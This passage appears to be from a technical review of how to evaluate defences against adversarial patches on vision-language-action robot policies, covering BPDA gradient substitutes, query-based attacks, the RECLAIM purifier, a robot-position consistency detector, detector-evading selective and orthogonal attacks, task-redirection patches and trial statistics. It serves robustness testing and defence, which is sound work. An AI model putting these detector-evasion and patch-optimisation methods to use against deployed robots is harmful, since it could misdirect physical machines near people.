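In the simplest version h is the identity, h(x) = x, so the fourth step copies the gradient unchanged. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library for adversarial attacks, includes a wrapper that does this in one line of code. The attack must use the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another. The substitute's gradients are slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more updates than an ordinary attack.

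The identity is a good substitute if g(x) ≈ x, as with mild blur or JPEG compression. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes processing steps designed to defeat BPDA by violating this condition. A purifier that repaints regions violates it too. It leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but under the patch its output is unrelated to its input. The identity would then apply the gradient for the repainted pixels to patch pixels that never reach the policy.

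A better substitute for such a purifier replaces the hard mask with a soft one on the backward pass,

B̃ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − τ)/s)),

where s controls how gradual the switch is. The gradient now includes a term for how each patch pixel affects the suspicion score, so the attacker can work on getting past the purifier. The choice of s matters a great deal. For a score 2 units above the threshold, the slope of B̃ is about 0.1 with s = 1 but only 0.00000002 with s = 0.1, which is as useless as the original zero. If s is too large, the soft mask hardly resembles the real one. Evaluators should try several values.

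Some purifiers, such as DIFFender, restore the image with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Their exact gradient can be computed, but this takes a lot of time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore uses BPDA with the identity, averaged over random draws. If this attack fails, an attack using the exact gradient might still succeed.

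An evaluator can easily test whether a borrowed gradient is useful by moving the patch a short way along it, running the real defended policy, and comparing the change in loss with the changes from steps of the same length in random directions. If the borrowed gradient does no better than the random directions, h is a poor substitute.

### Attacks that use only the actions

An attack that needs no gradient avoids the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* presents one called DURA, whose black-box form uses only the actions the policy returns.

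DURA starts from an ordinary picture, converts it into the internal code of a diffusion model, adds noise and then removes the noise step by step, steering the picture as it goes. To choose a direction at each step, it makes K noisy variants of the current code, turns each into a patch, pastes the patch into camera images and records how far the policy's actions are from the attacker's target, such as standing still. The estimated gradient is

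g = (1/K) Σ_k (L_k − b) · c · ε_k,

where ε_k is the noise in variant k, L_k is its loss, b is a baseline that reduces the estimate's variance, and c is a constant set by the noise level. DURA then steps against g, away from variants with a high loss. With 2,048 queries per update and 100 updates, one patch takes 204,800 queries.

Undefended OpenVLA averaged a 14.0% success rate over the four LIBERO suites with these patches, compared with 60.5% with an unoptimised picture. On π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs action tokens, the rates were 0% and 79.2%.

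With the same query budget, an older query-based method that optimises the pixels directly left OpenVLA with 57.7% success, barely lower than with the unoptimised picture. An evaluator who had tried only this method could have concluded that the undefended policy was fairly robust to black-box attacks. A failed gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Gradient-free attacks are mainly useful for revealing that a gradient attack is weak, which they do by outperforming it.

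### Fixed patches against purifiers

Simple image cleaning can fail even against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, OpenVLA's success rate under fixed patches was 19.0% without a defence, 20.8% with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 19.8% with Gaussian blur. Even with JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades an image, DURA patches left OpenVLA with 10% success and π0-FAST with none. Re-optimising these patches would add little, because they already show that S* is low.

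More elaborate purifiers do much better in fixed-patch tests. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared defences for models that locate people in images. They measured average precision, which is 100 if the model finds everyone and reports nobody who isn't there. Patches that hide people reduced it to 30.7 on average over eleven models. PAD, which uses a segmentation model to help locate the patch and then removes it, raised the average to 76.1, and NutNet raised it to 76.5. DIFFender averaged 56.2 but fell to 12.0 in its worst case.

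Zheng and colleagues describe these patches as a worst case because they made them with full access to the models. But they did not include the defences in that optimisation, so these are still fixed patches when used to test a purifier. In separate tests, they found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share. Complexity and randomness also make gradients hard to obtain, so it is unclear whether the complex and random defences protect well or are merely difficult to attack with the usual tools.

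Their study also gives a reason to judge a purifier by how often attacks succeed against it rather than by how well it finds the patch. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose accuracy was only average. For a robot, the equivalent measure is how many tasks it completes.

### RECLAIM, step by step

*RECLAIM* describes a purifier built for robot policies. It needs no training and no second model, because it uses the policy's own attention and action probabilities to decide what to clean.

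RECLAIM makes a "full decision" every 20 control steps. It scores each image tile by dividing the running mean of the visual encoder's attention to that tile by its running standard deviation, so tiles that receive steady attention score highly. A patch that stays in place tends to score highly, but so does the gripper, which the policy attends to for good reason. RECLAIM therefore uses the joint readings to work out where the arm should appear and multiplies each tile's score by exp(−G), where G runs from 0 for a tile with no robot in it to 1 for a tile filled by the robot, which keeps 37% of its score. It then groups the remaining high-scoring tiles into at most five boxes.

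For each box it has nine possible treatments, including grey fill, blur, median colours and an inpainting method called Telea that extends the surrounding pixels inwards. RECLAIM applies a treatment, runs the policy on the edited image and computes

J = r + 0.3 · ΔH / (s_H + |ΔH|).

Here r is the fraction by which attention to the box fell, ΔH is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its next action (measured by entropy), and s_H is a scale taken from normal images. The uncertainty term lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the fall in attention usually decides which treatment scores highest. To qualify, a treatment must also be supported by a different kind of treatment on the same box, meaning that both leave the policy's attention to the rest of the scene nearly the same. Subject to some final checks, RECLAIM applies the qualifying treatment with the highest J. If none qualifies, the policy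 receives the image unchanged.

RECLAIM also stores up to three recent box-treatment pairs for 120 control steps and includes them as candidates in later full decisions. Between full decisions, it keeps applying the current treatment as long as the box doesn't conflict with the robot's position and the policy's action tokens look valid. If either check fails, the policy receives uncleaned images until the next full decision.

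The table shows success rates in per cent for OpenVLA, averaged over the four suites. Each figure comes from 240 rollouts, one for each combination of 40 tasks, two starting states and three patch positions.

| Attack | Undefended | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| UADA | 0.00 | 52.92 |
| EDPA | 3.33 | 53.75 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.00 | 54.58 |
| UPA | 8.75 | 38.33 |

Without a patch, the average barely changed, from 68.75% to 67.50%, but the rate on Long fell from 50% to 30%. That drop is four rollouts out of 20, so it could be chance.

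Under UADA, a faster implementation of PAD reached 40.83% success. APEX, which extracts suspicious regions and inpaints them, ran only on the Object and Goal suites, where it averaged 47.50%, compared with 59.17% for PAD and 67.50% for RECLAIM. Across all suites, RECLAIM beat PAD by 12 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference if the rollouts are independent. It beat a version of itself restricted to Telea inpainting by only 5 points, about one standard error, so the benefit of choosing among nine treatments is uncertain. RECLAIM helped much less on a second policy, NORA, where it raised success under UADA from 37.08% to 40.12%.

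All these tests used pre-generated patches, and *RECLAIM* reports no attack optimised against the defended policy. The results suggest that such an attack would matter. Of the four attacks, UPA did the least damage to the undefended policy and the most to the defended one, so an attacker who chose a patch by its effect on the undefended policy would have discarded the one that worked best against RECLAIM.

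### What an adaptive test of RECLAIM would include

An adaptive attack on RECLAIM would have to cover its choice of region, its choice of treatment and its memory.

The defence selects regions using a threshold, so the attack needs a smooth substitute for that step, computed from the same attention scores and the same discount for the robot's position. Otherwise the optimiser gets no information about how to keep the patch out of the five boxes or shift the boxes elsewhere.

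The attack must also include the treatment, since the policy acts on the treated image. J rewards a treatment that reduces attention to the box and makes the policy more certain, but neither part measures whether the resulting action is correct, and a policy can be certain of a wrong action. The attacker could look for patches that make RECLAIM select a harmful edit, as well as patches that still work after a helpful one.

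RECLAIM has memory, so its treatment of one image depends on the images before it. The attacker therefore has to optimise on sequences, rather than on separate images in random order as in the usual loop. Each sequence must span at least one full decision and the 19 steps after it, and preferably several such intervals. When the memory was removed and RECLAIM made a fresh decision at every step, its success rate under UADA fell to 4.17%. This was a change to the defence, not an attack, but it suggests that a patch could do a lot of damage by interrupting a good treatment, even if RECLAIM finds the patch at most full decisions.

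The evaluator can start with an easier version by keeping the box and treatment RECLAIM chose for the original patch and re-optimising the patch under that treatment. If the policy fails, the treatment lets too much of the patch through. Otherwise, the next step is to let RECLAIM choose the box and treatment again as the patch changes.

### Delay as a target

RECLAIM takes 0.26 seconds at an ordinary control step but 5.85 seconds on average at a full decision. For a robot that needs a new action five times a second, the longer delay lasts about 29 control steps, during which the arm either holds still or moves on an outdated decision. A simulator pauses during the delay, but objects and people near a real robot may move.

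An attacker could try to lengthen this delay. A full decision takes about as long as 22 runs of the undefended policy, but five boxes with nine treatments each allow 45 fresh edits. If each edit needs its own run, a patch that made RECLAIM evaluate all 45 could roughly double the delay. An adaptive test should therefore record the longest delay under attack as well as the success rate, and specify what the robot does while it waits.

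Slow defences also take longer to attack. Suppose an evaluator attacks each defence with DURA's budget of 204,800 queries, one image each, on a single graphics processor. At the average times per control step in the *RECLAIM* tests, the search would take 31 hours for RECLAIM, nearly six days for the faster PAD and 15 days for APEX. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image for the original PAD, and at that speed the search would take 71 days. An evaluator with a fixed computing budget will therefore search less thoroughly against a slower defence, which will make it look better even if it is no more robust.

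### Checking the robot's apparent position

The detector that Wang, Xu and Li propose relies on information that a patch cannot change. A robot measures its own joint angles, so software can calculate where the gripper should appear in the camera image. If the visual features indicate a different position, something is wrong with the image.

The designers first collect the features of robot tiles and background tiles from clean images and fit a normal distribution to each group. At run time, they measure how much closer each tile's features are to the robot distribution than to the background distribution, with distances scaled by each distribution's spread. A softmax turns these values into weights w_k that add up to 1 and are largest where the features look most like the robot. The score is

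D_PV = √( Σ_k w_k · d_k² ),

where d_k is the distance from tile k to the nearest tile in which the robot should appear. If all the weight falls on the robot, the score is 0. If 10% of it falls on a patch six tiles away, the score is √(0.1 × 36), or about 1.9 tiles.

Wang, Xu and Li set the alarm threshold without using any attack. They pasted random-noise patches onto clean images and allowed at most 5% of them to cause an alarm. After an alarm, the defence ranks the tiles outside the expected robot region by their contribution to the score. It then removes them one by one from the visual encoder's attention until the score falls below the threshold or the defence has removed the maximum number of tiles.

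For detection on single images, the paper reports the AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. The consistency detector's AUROC, averaged over the four suites, was at least 0.990 for each of seven patch attacks on OpenVLA and at least 0.986 for each of three on π0. A simpler check, which compares an image's features with those of known clean images, matched or slightly outperformed it on π0's patches. Using the joint readings helped more when the attack pasted in a picture of a second robot arm. Against this attack on OpenVLA, the consistency detector reached 0.974, while the best alternative reached 0.781.

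All the patches in these tests were fixed. With the full defence running, OpenVLA's average success rate was between 60.5% and 64.5% under the seven patch attacks, compared with less than 5% under each attack without the defence. Its clean rate was 68.0% with or without the defence. π0's success rate under attack was between 89.3% and 92.3% with the defence, close to its clean rate of about 92%.

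### Two adaptive tests of the detector

Unlike RECLAIM's designers, Wang, Xu and Li also optimised patches with the defence in mind. They added a penalty with weight λ to the loss of UADA, which pushes the action towards the largest possible error. In one test, the penalty was the change in the features of the robot tiles,

L = L_UADA + λ · mean( ‖z'_k − z_k‖² / ‖z_k‖² ),

and in the other, it was the detector's own score,

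L = L_UADA + λ · D_PV.

In both tests, a patch with a small λ remained damaging but disturbed the robot's features or was easy to detect. Using a large λ preserved the features or made the patch harder to detect, but the patch then did little more damage than random noise. Wang, Xu and Li conclude that the defence is difficult to circumvent with the attacks they evaluated.

Testing this way gives better evidence than testing any number of fixed patches, and the second test directly targets the quantity that triggers the alarm. The first test is less direct because it penalises every change in the robot's features, whereas the detector checks only where robot-like features are. A patch could change the robot's features considerably without triggering the alarm. The first test therefore mainly supports the claim that UADA works by disturbing how the policy perceives the robot.

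Both tests are also much narrower than the evaluation with fixed patches, as they use only the UADA attack family on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite. They do not include π0, whose flow-matching output needs a different loss. Neither loss includes the masking that follows an alarm, yet an attacker need not avoid the alarm if the policy still fails after masking. Tiles in the expected robot region are exempt from masking and add nothing to the score, so a patch close to the gripper's path is an obvious case to try. Fixed patches one to three tiles from the robot remained detectable, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every case, but nobody had optimised them to exploit the exemption.

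### Two goals in one loss

Another weakness is that the attacker combines two goals, causing a large action error and keeping the score below the alarm threshold, in a weighted sum, which can miss patches that achieve both. In an example with invented numbers, three patches are available, the threshold is 5, and the attacker maximises the error minus λ times the score.

| Patch | Action error | Detector score | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.9 | Total, λ = 1.5 |
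|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patch B does damage without triggering the alarm, but it never has the highest total. Patch A has the highest total for every λ below 0.9, and C for every λ above it. As λ increases, the attacker therefore switches from a damaging patch that triggers the alarm to a harmless one that doesn't. Wang, Xu and Li observed this pattern, but it would also appear if no patch like B existed, so their tests cannot show whether one does.

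Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identify a related problem on image detectors, which they call perturbation waste. Once the score is below the threshold, lowering it further doesn't help the attacker, but a weighted sum still rewards it at the expense of the other goal. They also point out that λ has to suit the whole search, and that there may be no single value that does.

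Their selective attack works on one goal at a time. While the classifier still gives the wrong answer for the attacker's purposes, each step follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. Once the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label, the steps follow the detector's gradient instead. The two gradients can point in nearly opposite directions, in which case each step undoes the one before. Their orthogonal attack therefore removes the conflicting part. If a is the gradient for the current goal and b the gradient for the other, the step follows

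a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b,

which is perpendicular to b and so leaves the other goal almost unchanged if the step is small.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen wrong label without being detected, when each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of normal images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.01.

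| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 37.4 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | not run | 98.8 |

The steganalysis detector counts pixel patterns, and this counting has no usable gradient, so the attack used a differentiable approximation of it. The detector's final classifier was also replaced with a small neural network, so the result applies to a variant of the published detector.

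The comparison is with the attacks used in the original evaluations, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same detectors, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the goals. These attacks also fit faint noise to one image at a time, while a patch has to work across many frames. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly. Still, an attack that changes only a few lines of code overcame all four detectors, which had looked strong in their original evaluations. The large gap between the two attacks on Dense Layer Analysis is a reason to run both.

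For the consistency detector, the selective rule could work on batches of frames. If the score exceeds the threshold in more than a small share of the frames, the next step lowers the score in those frames. Otherwise, the next step increases the action error. This attack needs no λ.

### Patches that change only what the policy makes of the objects

Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their detector cannot stop every attack. A patch might change how the policy perceives the objects without changing how it perceives the robot. D_PV would then stay low even as the robot reached for the wrong object. They respond that such a patch may require detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, and so may not transfer well to other tasks. They present the defence as a first step against patches that do transfer.

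That is a reasonable limit on the claim, but an attacker who can put a sheet of paper on the workbench can usually see what else is there. One term of the loss in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* already targets objects, by moving the policy's attention for the nouns in the instruction away from the objects they name. Without the other term, which concerns the arm's movement, the attack still reduced OpenVLA's average success rate to about 33%.

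It is unclear whether such patches would evade the detector, because UADA also has no term for the robot, yet its patches disturb the robot's features. The attack also places its patch where the policy's attention is highest, so some of the failures may occur because the patch covers an object. To test the detector where its designers expect it to be weakest, an evaluation could keep the patch clear of the objects, optimise it with the noun term, and use selective or orthogonal steps to stay below the alarm threshold.

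## Measuring success in full robot runs and with printed patches

Attack losses, action errors and alarm rates all come from single camera frames, often prerecorded ones. In a rollout, each action changes the next frame, so an attack or defence that does well on single frames can still do badly in rollouts.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* illustrates this for attacks. Its method, TRACO, looks for a visual perturbation that makes the robot carry out the attacker's task while the user's instruction stays the same. In one scene, TRACO's perturbation succeeded, while three others optimised on frames from a recorded run of the attacker's task failed. Those three had a lower action error on the recorded frames, but in execution the arm strayed further from the intended path. The recorded frames show a robot already doing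 the attacker's task correctly. One slightly wrong movement takes the real robot into a situation that the recording doesn't contain, where a perturbation fitted to the recording may not work. An average error also hides which errors matter, since more accurate placing movements lower it but are useless if the robot never grasped the object.

TRACO therefore alternates between running the robot and updating the perturbation. In each round, it runs the policy under the current perturbation and finds where the gripper leaves the path of a successful reference run. It then computes what the policy would do at that point and at earlier checkpoints if given the attacker's instruction, and adjusts the perturbation to produce those outputs. At the end, it keeps the perturbation that completed the attacker's task most often, regardless of its loss. An evaluator could run the same loop with a defence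 switched on, so that the optimisation uses situations the defended robot reaches.

For the same reason, the defence has to run at every step. If it cleans one frame badly, the arm moves wrongly, and the next frame shows a scene that no recording of a clean run contains. The patch also has to stay in view throughout, because removing it after a few steps gives the robot time to recover that it would not have with a printed sheet.

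Frame-level scores for defences are also loosely related to task success. In the tests of Wang, Xu and Li, UMA, a patch attack from Wang, Han and colleagues, was among the easiest of seven attacks to detect (AUROC 0.999). Yet OpenVLA's success rate with the defence running was lowest under UMA, at 60.5%, although the differences between attacks were within sampling error. In *RECLAIM*, removing the discount for the robot's own position reduced the share of the patch that the defence covered from 78.8% to 68.7%, but success fell by only 2.5 points, about half a standard error.

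### False alarms over a rollout

The consistency detector, which compares the robot's apparent position with its joint readings, raised a false alarm on an average of 1.7% of clean OpenVLA frames. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 frames would be

1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The expected number is 3.4 per rollout. A rollout can last longer than 200 steps, since the limit in LIBERO is 220 for Spatial and 520 for Long. The average also combines suites with different rates, such as 2.8% on Spatial and zero on Object.

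Successive frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene under the same light. If one frame triggers a false alarm, the next probably will too. If false alarms came in blocks of 20 frames, a 200-frame rollout would contain ten independent blocks, and the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.983¹⁰, or about 16%. In the extreme case, where every frame of a rollout raises an alarm or none does, the chance would be 1.7%. The same frame-level rate could therefore mean false alarms in anywhere from a few rollouts to almost all of them.

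A camera knocked out of position is an example of a lasting cause. Wang, Xu and Li found that their score distinguished normal frames from those taken by a camera turned by five degrees, with an AUROC of about 0.95. They present this as a useful way to notice a displaced camera. But the displacement persists, so the robot could raise alarms for the whole run although nobody has attacked it. Requiring several consecutive alarms before reacting would remove isolated false alarms but not these.

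An evaluator should therefore count the clean rollouts that contain at least one alarm, and measure how the alarms affect task success. If the robot stops at every alarm, frequent false alarms would make it nearly useless. Wang, Xu and Li's defence instead masks parts of the image and lets the robot continue. OpenVLA's average clean success rate was unchanged with this defence, so the false alarms apparently had little effect on it.

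### Control patches and matched rollouts

Control patches of the same size and in the same places as the optimised patch help to separate the effect of its pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene. A grey square covers the same area without adding texture. A shuffled patch contains the optimised patch's pixels in random order, which keeps the colours but removes the pattern. A random noise patch adds unoptimised texture.

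The controls can account for much of the drop in success. On Long, Liu and colleagues found that FastWAM succeeded 93% of the time without a patch, 42% with random noise beneath the object and 9% with their optimised patch. The noise alone lowered success by 51 percentage points, compared with 84 for the optimised patch.

*RECLAIM* includes grey and shuffled patches. The clean figures come from only 20 rollouts per suite, compared with 60 for each patch, because the researchers tested each patch in three positions from every starting state. They fixed these positions before the evaluation, so they could not choose them afterwards to favour the defence. The table shows success rates in per cent.

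| Patch | Defence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| None | RECLAIM | 85.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Grey | None | 80.0 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| Grey | RECLAIM | 58.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 28.3 | 59.2 |
| Shuffled | None | 70.0 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 43.3 | 69.6 |
| Shuffled | RECLAIM | 63.3 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 18.3 | 61.3 |
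| Optimised (UADA) | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised (UADA) | RECLAIM | 38.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

Without the defence, the grey and shuffled patches barely change the average, so nearly all of UADA's damage must come from the optimised pattern, not the patch positions.

RECLAIM probably harms performance on Long when there is no attack. The fall in clean success from 50% to 30% could be chance on its own, but success also fell by 25 points with both the grey and the shuffled control patches, with 60 rollouts in each condition. Each of these 25-point drops is about three times its standard error if the rollouts are independent. The 60 rollouts share 20 starting states, so the true uncertainty is larger, but three drops in the same direction are hard to dismiss.

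With the defence running, the robot did better on Long under UADA than with a harmless patch or no patch, possibly because RECLAIM edits useful parts of the image when there is no optimised patch to find. The region it edited overlapped the patch by an average of 50.8% for UADA, but by 1.5% for the shuffled patch and 0.8% for the grey one.

The table also shows how unreliable a baseline from a few clean rollouts can be. On Goal, the undefended robot succeeded more often with a shuffled patch (81.7%) than without a patch (60.0%), more likely because 20 clean rollouts gave an inaccurate baseline than because the shuffled patch helped.

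Matching the starting states makes a comparison more precise, because some states are harder than others. Suppose an evaluator runs a policy with and without a defence from the same 100 starting states. Both versions succeed from 60 states and both fail from 28, while only the defended version succeeds from ten and only the undefended one from two. The success rates are 70% and 62%. Treated as unrelated samples, they differ by 8 points with a standard error of 6.7. But only the 12 states with different outcomes carry information about the difference, and the paired standard error is

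√(10 + 2 − (10 − 2)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. The same rollouts thus give an answer twice as precise, provided that the evaluator records the outcome for each starting state and not just the totals.

If the robot has several cameras, the evaluator should attack each one alone and then all of them together. In the SN-TRV study by Zhang and colleagues, the undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on Goal 97.2% of the time without a patch, 88.8% with a patch in the main camera's view, 61.4% with one in the wrist camera's view and 22.2% with both. A test of the main camera alone would have shown a drop of only 8.4 points for a defence to recover. With SN-TRV, which adds parameter changes learned on other tasks, the three patched rates were 97.0%, 97.2% and 95.4% under the same fixed patches.

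### Printed patches on real robots

A printed patch has to work despite the printer's colours, reflections and the camera's processing, none of which a simulator reproduces exactly. Physical trials report success counts or rates for three defences. A fourth study tests an attack without a defence. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are calculated from the published results by a method described below.

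| Study | Trials per figure | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency detector | 20 | 95 (76–99) | 25 (11–47) | 80 (58–92) |
| SARF | 300 over three tasks | 72.0 (67–77) | 23.0 (19–28) | 65.0 (59–70) |
| SN-TRV | 400 over four tasks | 68.0 (63–72) | 20.3 (17–24) | 45.8 (41–51) |
| Partially observable attack, bottle task | 50 | 72 (58–83) | 12 (6–24) | Not tested |
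| Partially observable attack, tiger task | 50 | 58 (44–71) | 8 (3–19) | Not tested |

Wang, Xu and Li tested the consistency detector with OpenVLA on a WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials, 5 of 20 with a printed UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. UPA was the least damaging of their seven patch attacks in simulation. They ran their adaptive attacks only in simulation and report no printed patch optimised against the defence.

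They also report that the defence detected the attack in all 20 trials. This result is hard to interpret because they do not say in how many clean trials the defence raised an alarm. If one alarm counts as a detection, then in long trials even a poor detector will detect nearly every attack, and it may raise an alarm in nearly every clean trial too.

SARF fine-tunes the visual encoder to keep the policy's attention on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a PiPER arm on picking and placing, opening a drawer and stacking. They ran 100 trials for each task and condition, with random object positions, varied camera views and a random trial order. Without the random order, a change in lighting during the day could affect one condition more than another. Under a printed AGSD patch, SARF raised success from 32% to 74% on picking and placing, from 23% to 63% on the drawer and from 14% to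 58% on stacking. Adversarial fine-tuning averaged 40.7%.

Zhang and colleagues re-optimised AGSD against SARF in simulation, but they describe the physical patch as the "same" for all the policies, so they cannot have re-optimised it separately for each one. They do not say which policy they made it for, but its strong effect on the original policy suggests it was that one. The physical result for SARF is therefore best treated as a fixed-patch result. They also printed patches from 5 to 20 cm wide without giving separate results for each size, so it is unclear what patch size the 65% applies to.

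Zhang and colleagues tested SN-TRV on a PiPER arm controlled by π0 with two cameras, using four tasks and 100 trials per task and condition. SN-TRV raised average success under printed EDPA patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, and success on the longest task from 12% to 40%. Adversarial fine-tuning on the target task reached 48.5%. The researchers made these patches for the original policies and used EDPA's feature loss, although Tae and Lee's loss was much stronger against π0 in simulation. Both choices probably make the defended policy look stronger than it is.

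*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports 50 trials per task and condition with OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm. An 18 cm printed patch cut success from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a tiger from one bowl to another. The researchers mounted the patch on a rigid support, roughly facing the overhead camera. A patch that lies at an angle or curls at the edges might lower success less. The trials show that a printed patch can disrupt an undefended robot, but they provide no evidence about any defence.

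No physical results have been published for any of the three defences against a printed patch re-optimised to defeat it. This test would need little new equipment. An evaluator could optimise the patch through the defended policy on frames from the robot's own camera, print it and repeat the attacked trials. The SARF study already includes 1,200 physical trials over four conditions, and testing a re-optimised patch against SARF would add 300.

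None of the four studies reports a success rate for an unoptimised printed sheet of equal size, so some of the measured damage may come from covering part of the scene or from the presence of an unfamiliar object. The three defence studies also report no clean success rate for the defended robot. If a defence makes the physical robot perform worse when there is no attack, as RECLAIM probably does on Long in simulation, these trials would not show it.

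### How much a given number of trials can show

If a robot succeeds in k of n trials, the measured rate is p = k/n. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but for 19 successes in 20 its upper limit is about 105%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96. For 16 successes in 20 trials, it runs from 58% to 92%, and for 5 in 20, from 11% to 47%.

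These two intervals do not overlap, so the consistency detector almost certainly helped against this printed patch. Twenty trials are too few to tell whether it restored the robot's full ability. Combining the intervals for 19 clean successes and 16 defended successes gives a drop from clean to defended performance of between −7 and 37 percentage points. Even 20 detections in 20 trials are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84%.

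Each average in the SARF study covers 300 trials, which is enough to rule out much more. The 42-point improvement is far larger than sampling error, but the 7-point gap between the defended robot under attack and the undefended robot without a patch is only 1.9 times its standard error. In the SN-TRV study, adversarial fine-tuning leads SN-TRV by 2.7 points, which is less than one standard error even with 400 trials each.

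When the success rate is near 50%, about 100 trials give an interval of 10 percentage points either way, and about 400 give 5 points. Comparing two defences takes more trials. An evaluator needs about 350 for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%. Simulators can easily run this many. On a physical robot, it may be more realistic to look only for large differences, which 20 to 100 trials can be enough to detect.

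The intervals assume that trials are independent. They also apply only to the printed patch tested, so an evaluator who can run 300 trials may do better to use some of them to compare candidate patches.

### Harm that success rates miss

A success rate can miss harm even when a rollout succeeds. For example, a robot that knocks over a glass before putting the bowl on the plate still counts as successful.

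Doing the wrong task can be worse than doing no task, but an ordinary success rate records both only as failures of the user's task. The TRACO study counts how often the robot completes the attacker's task. In physical trials with a printed patch, TRACO made the robot pick up the wrong object in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the baseline attack. With so few trials, the difference could be chance.

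*Hidden in Plain Sight* demonstrates a different kind of failure on a Franka arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers put the printed patch in the camera's view, the arm moved to the attacker's target action and stayed still. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Adding and removing the patch within one run is a good way to show that it causes the behaviour, but a demonstration does not show how often the attack works. Standing still may be harmless beside a table but dangerous if the arm is holding something hot over a person.

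Delay can matter too. The partially observable study gives a rollout a score of 1 if it fails and otherwise

max(0, T_attack − T_clean) / (T_max + 1 − T_clean),

where T_attack and T_clean are the numbers of steps the robot needs with and without the patch, and T_max is the limit. If a task normally takes 100 steps, the limit is 220 and the attacked robot takes 160, the score is 60/121, or about 0.5. On Spatial, with a patch made from the first 30 frames, OpenVLA still succeeded 26.2% of the time, but the average score was 87.5%. The successful rollouts must therefore have used about half of their spare time on average. A defence that restores the success rate might leave much of this delay in place, or add its own.

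An evaluator could measure other kinds of harm by counting collisions, dropped objects, movements outside the permitted workspace and contact forces above a limit. The four physical studies in the table do not report such counts, although the partially observable study shows attacked robots handling objects incorrectly. These measurements can change which defence looks better. Suppose a robot with one defence succeeds in 60% of trials and collides in 30%, while a robot with another succeeds in 50%, stops safely in 48% and collides in 2%. The first defence has the higher success rate, but its robot collides in 15 times as many trials.

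Measuring rare harms also takes more trials than measuring ordinary failures. If a defended robot has no collisions in 20 trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its collision rate is still 16%. It falls to 3.7% after 100 trials without a collision and 1.3% after 300. Even that many trials could understate the risk if the patch was optimised for action error, because it may cause far fewer collisions than one optimised to make the arm hit something.

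## Certified defences and what remains to be tested

S* is the defended policy's success rate under the worst permitted patch. Attacks can give only an upper bound on S*, but a certified defence can give a lower bound that holds even if the attacker knows the defence completely.

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches after breaking two image-cleaning defences. It calculates, layer by layer, how much a patch could change the values inside the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, it certified 30.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the area, but was only 47.8% accurate on images without a patch. Training required too much computation for full-sized photographs.

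### Double masking for image labels

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks parts of the image instead of analysing the network, so it works with any classifier. Its square masks are regularly spaced so that at least one completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever the patch is. For a patch p pixels wide and mask positions s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

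In the first round, the classifier labels the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask that produced a minority label, it adds a second mask, trying each one in turn. If the first mask hid the patch, none of these double-masked images contains a patch pixel, so their labels should agree, and the defence returns that label. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks hides it and probably restores the true label. The labels then disagree, and the defence discards that minority label. If it discards every minority label, it returns the majority label.

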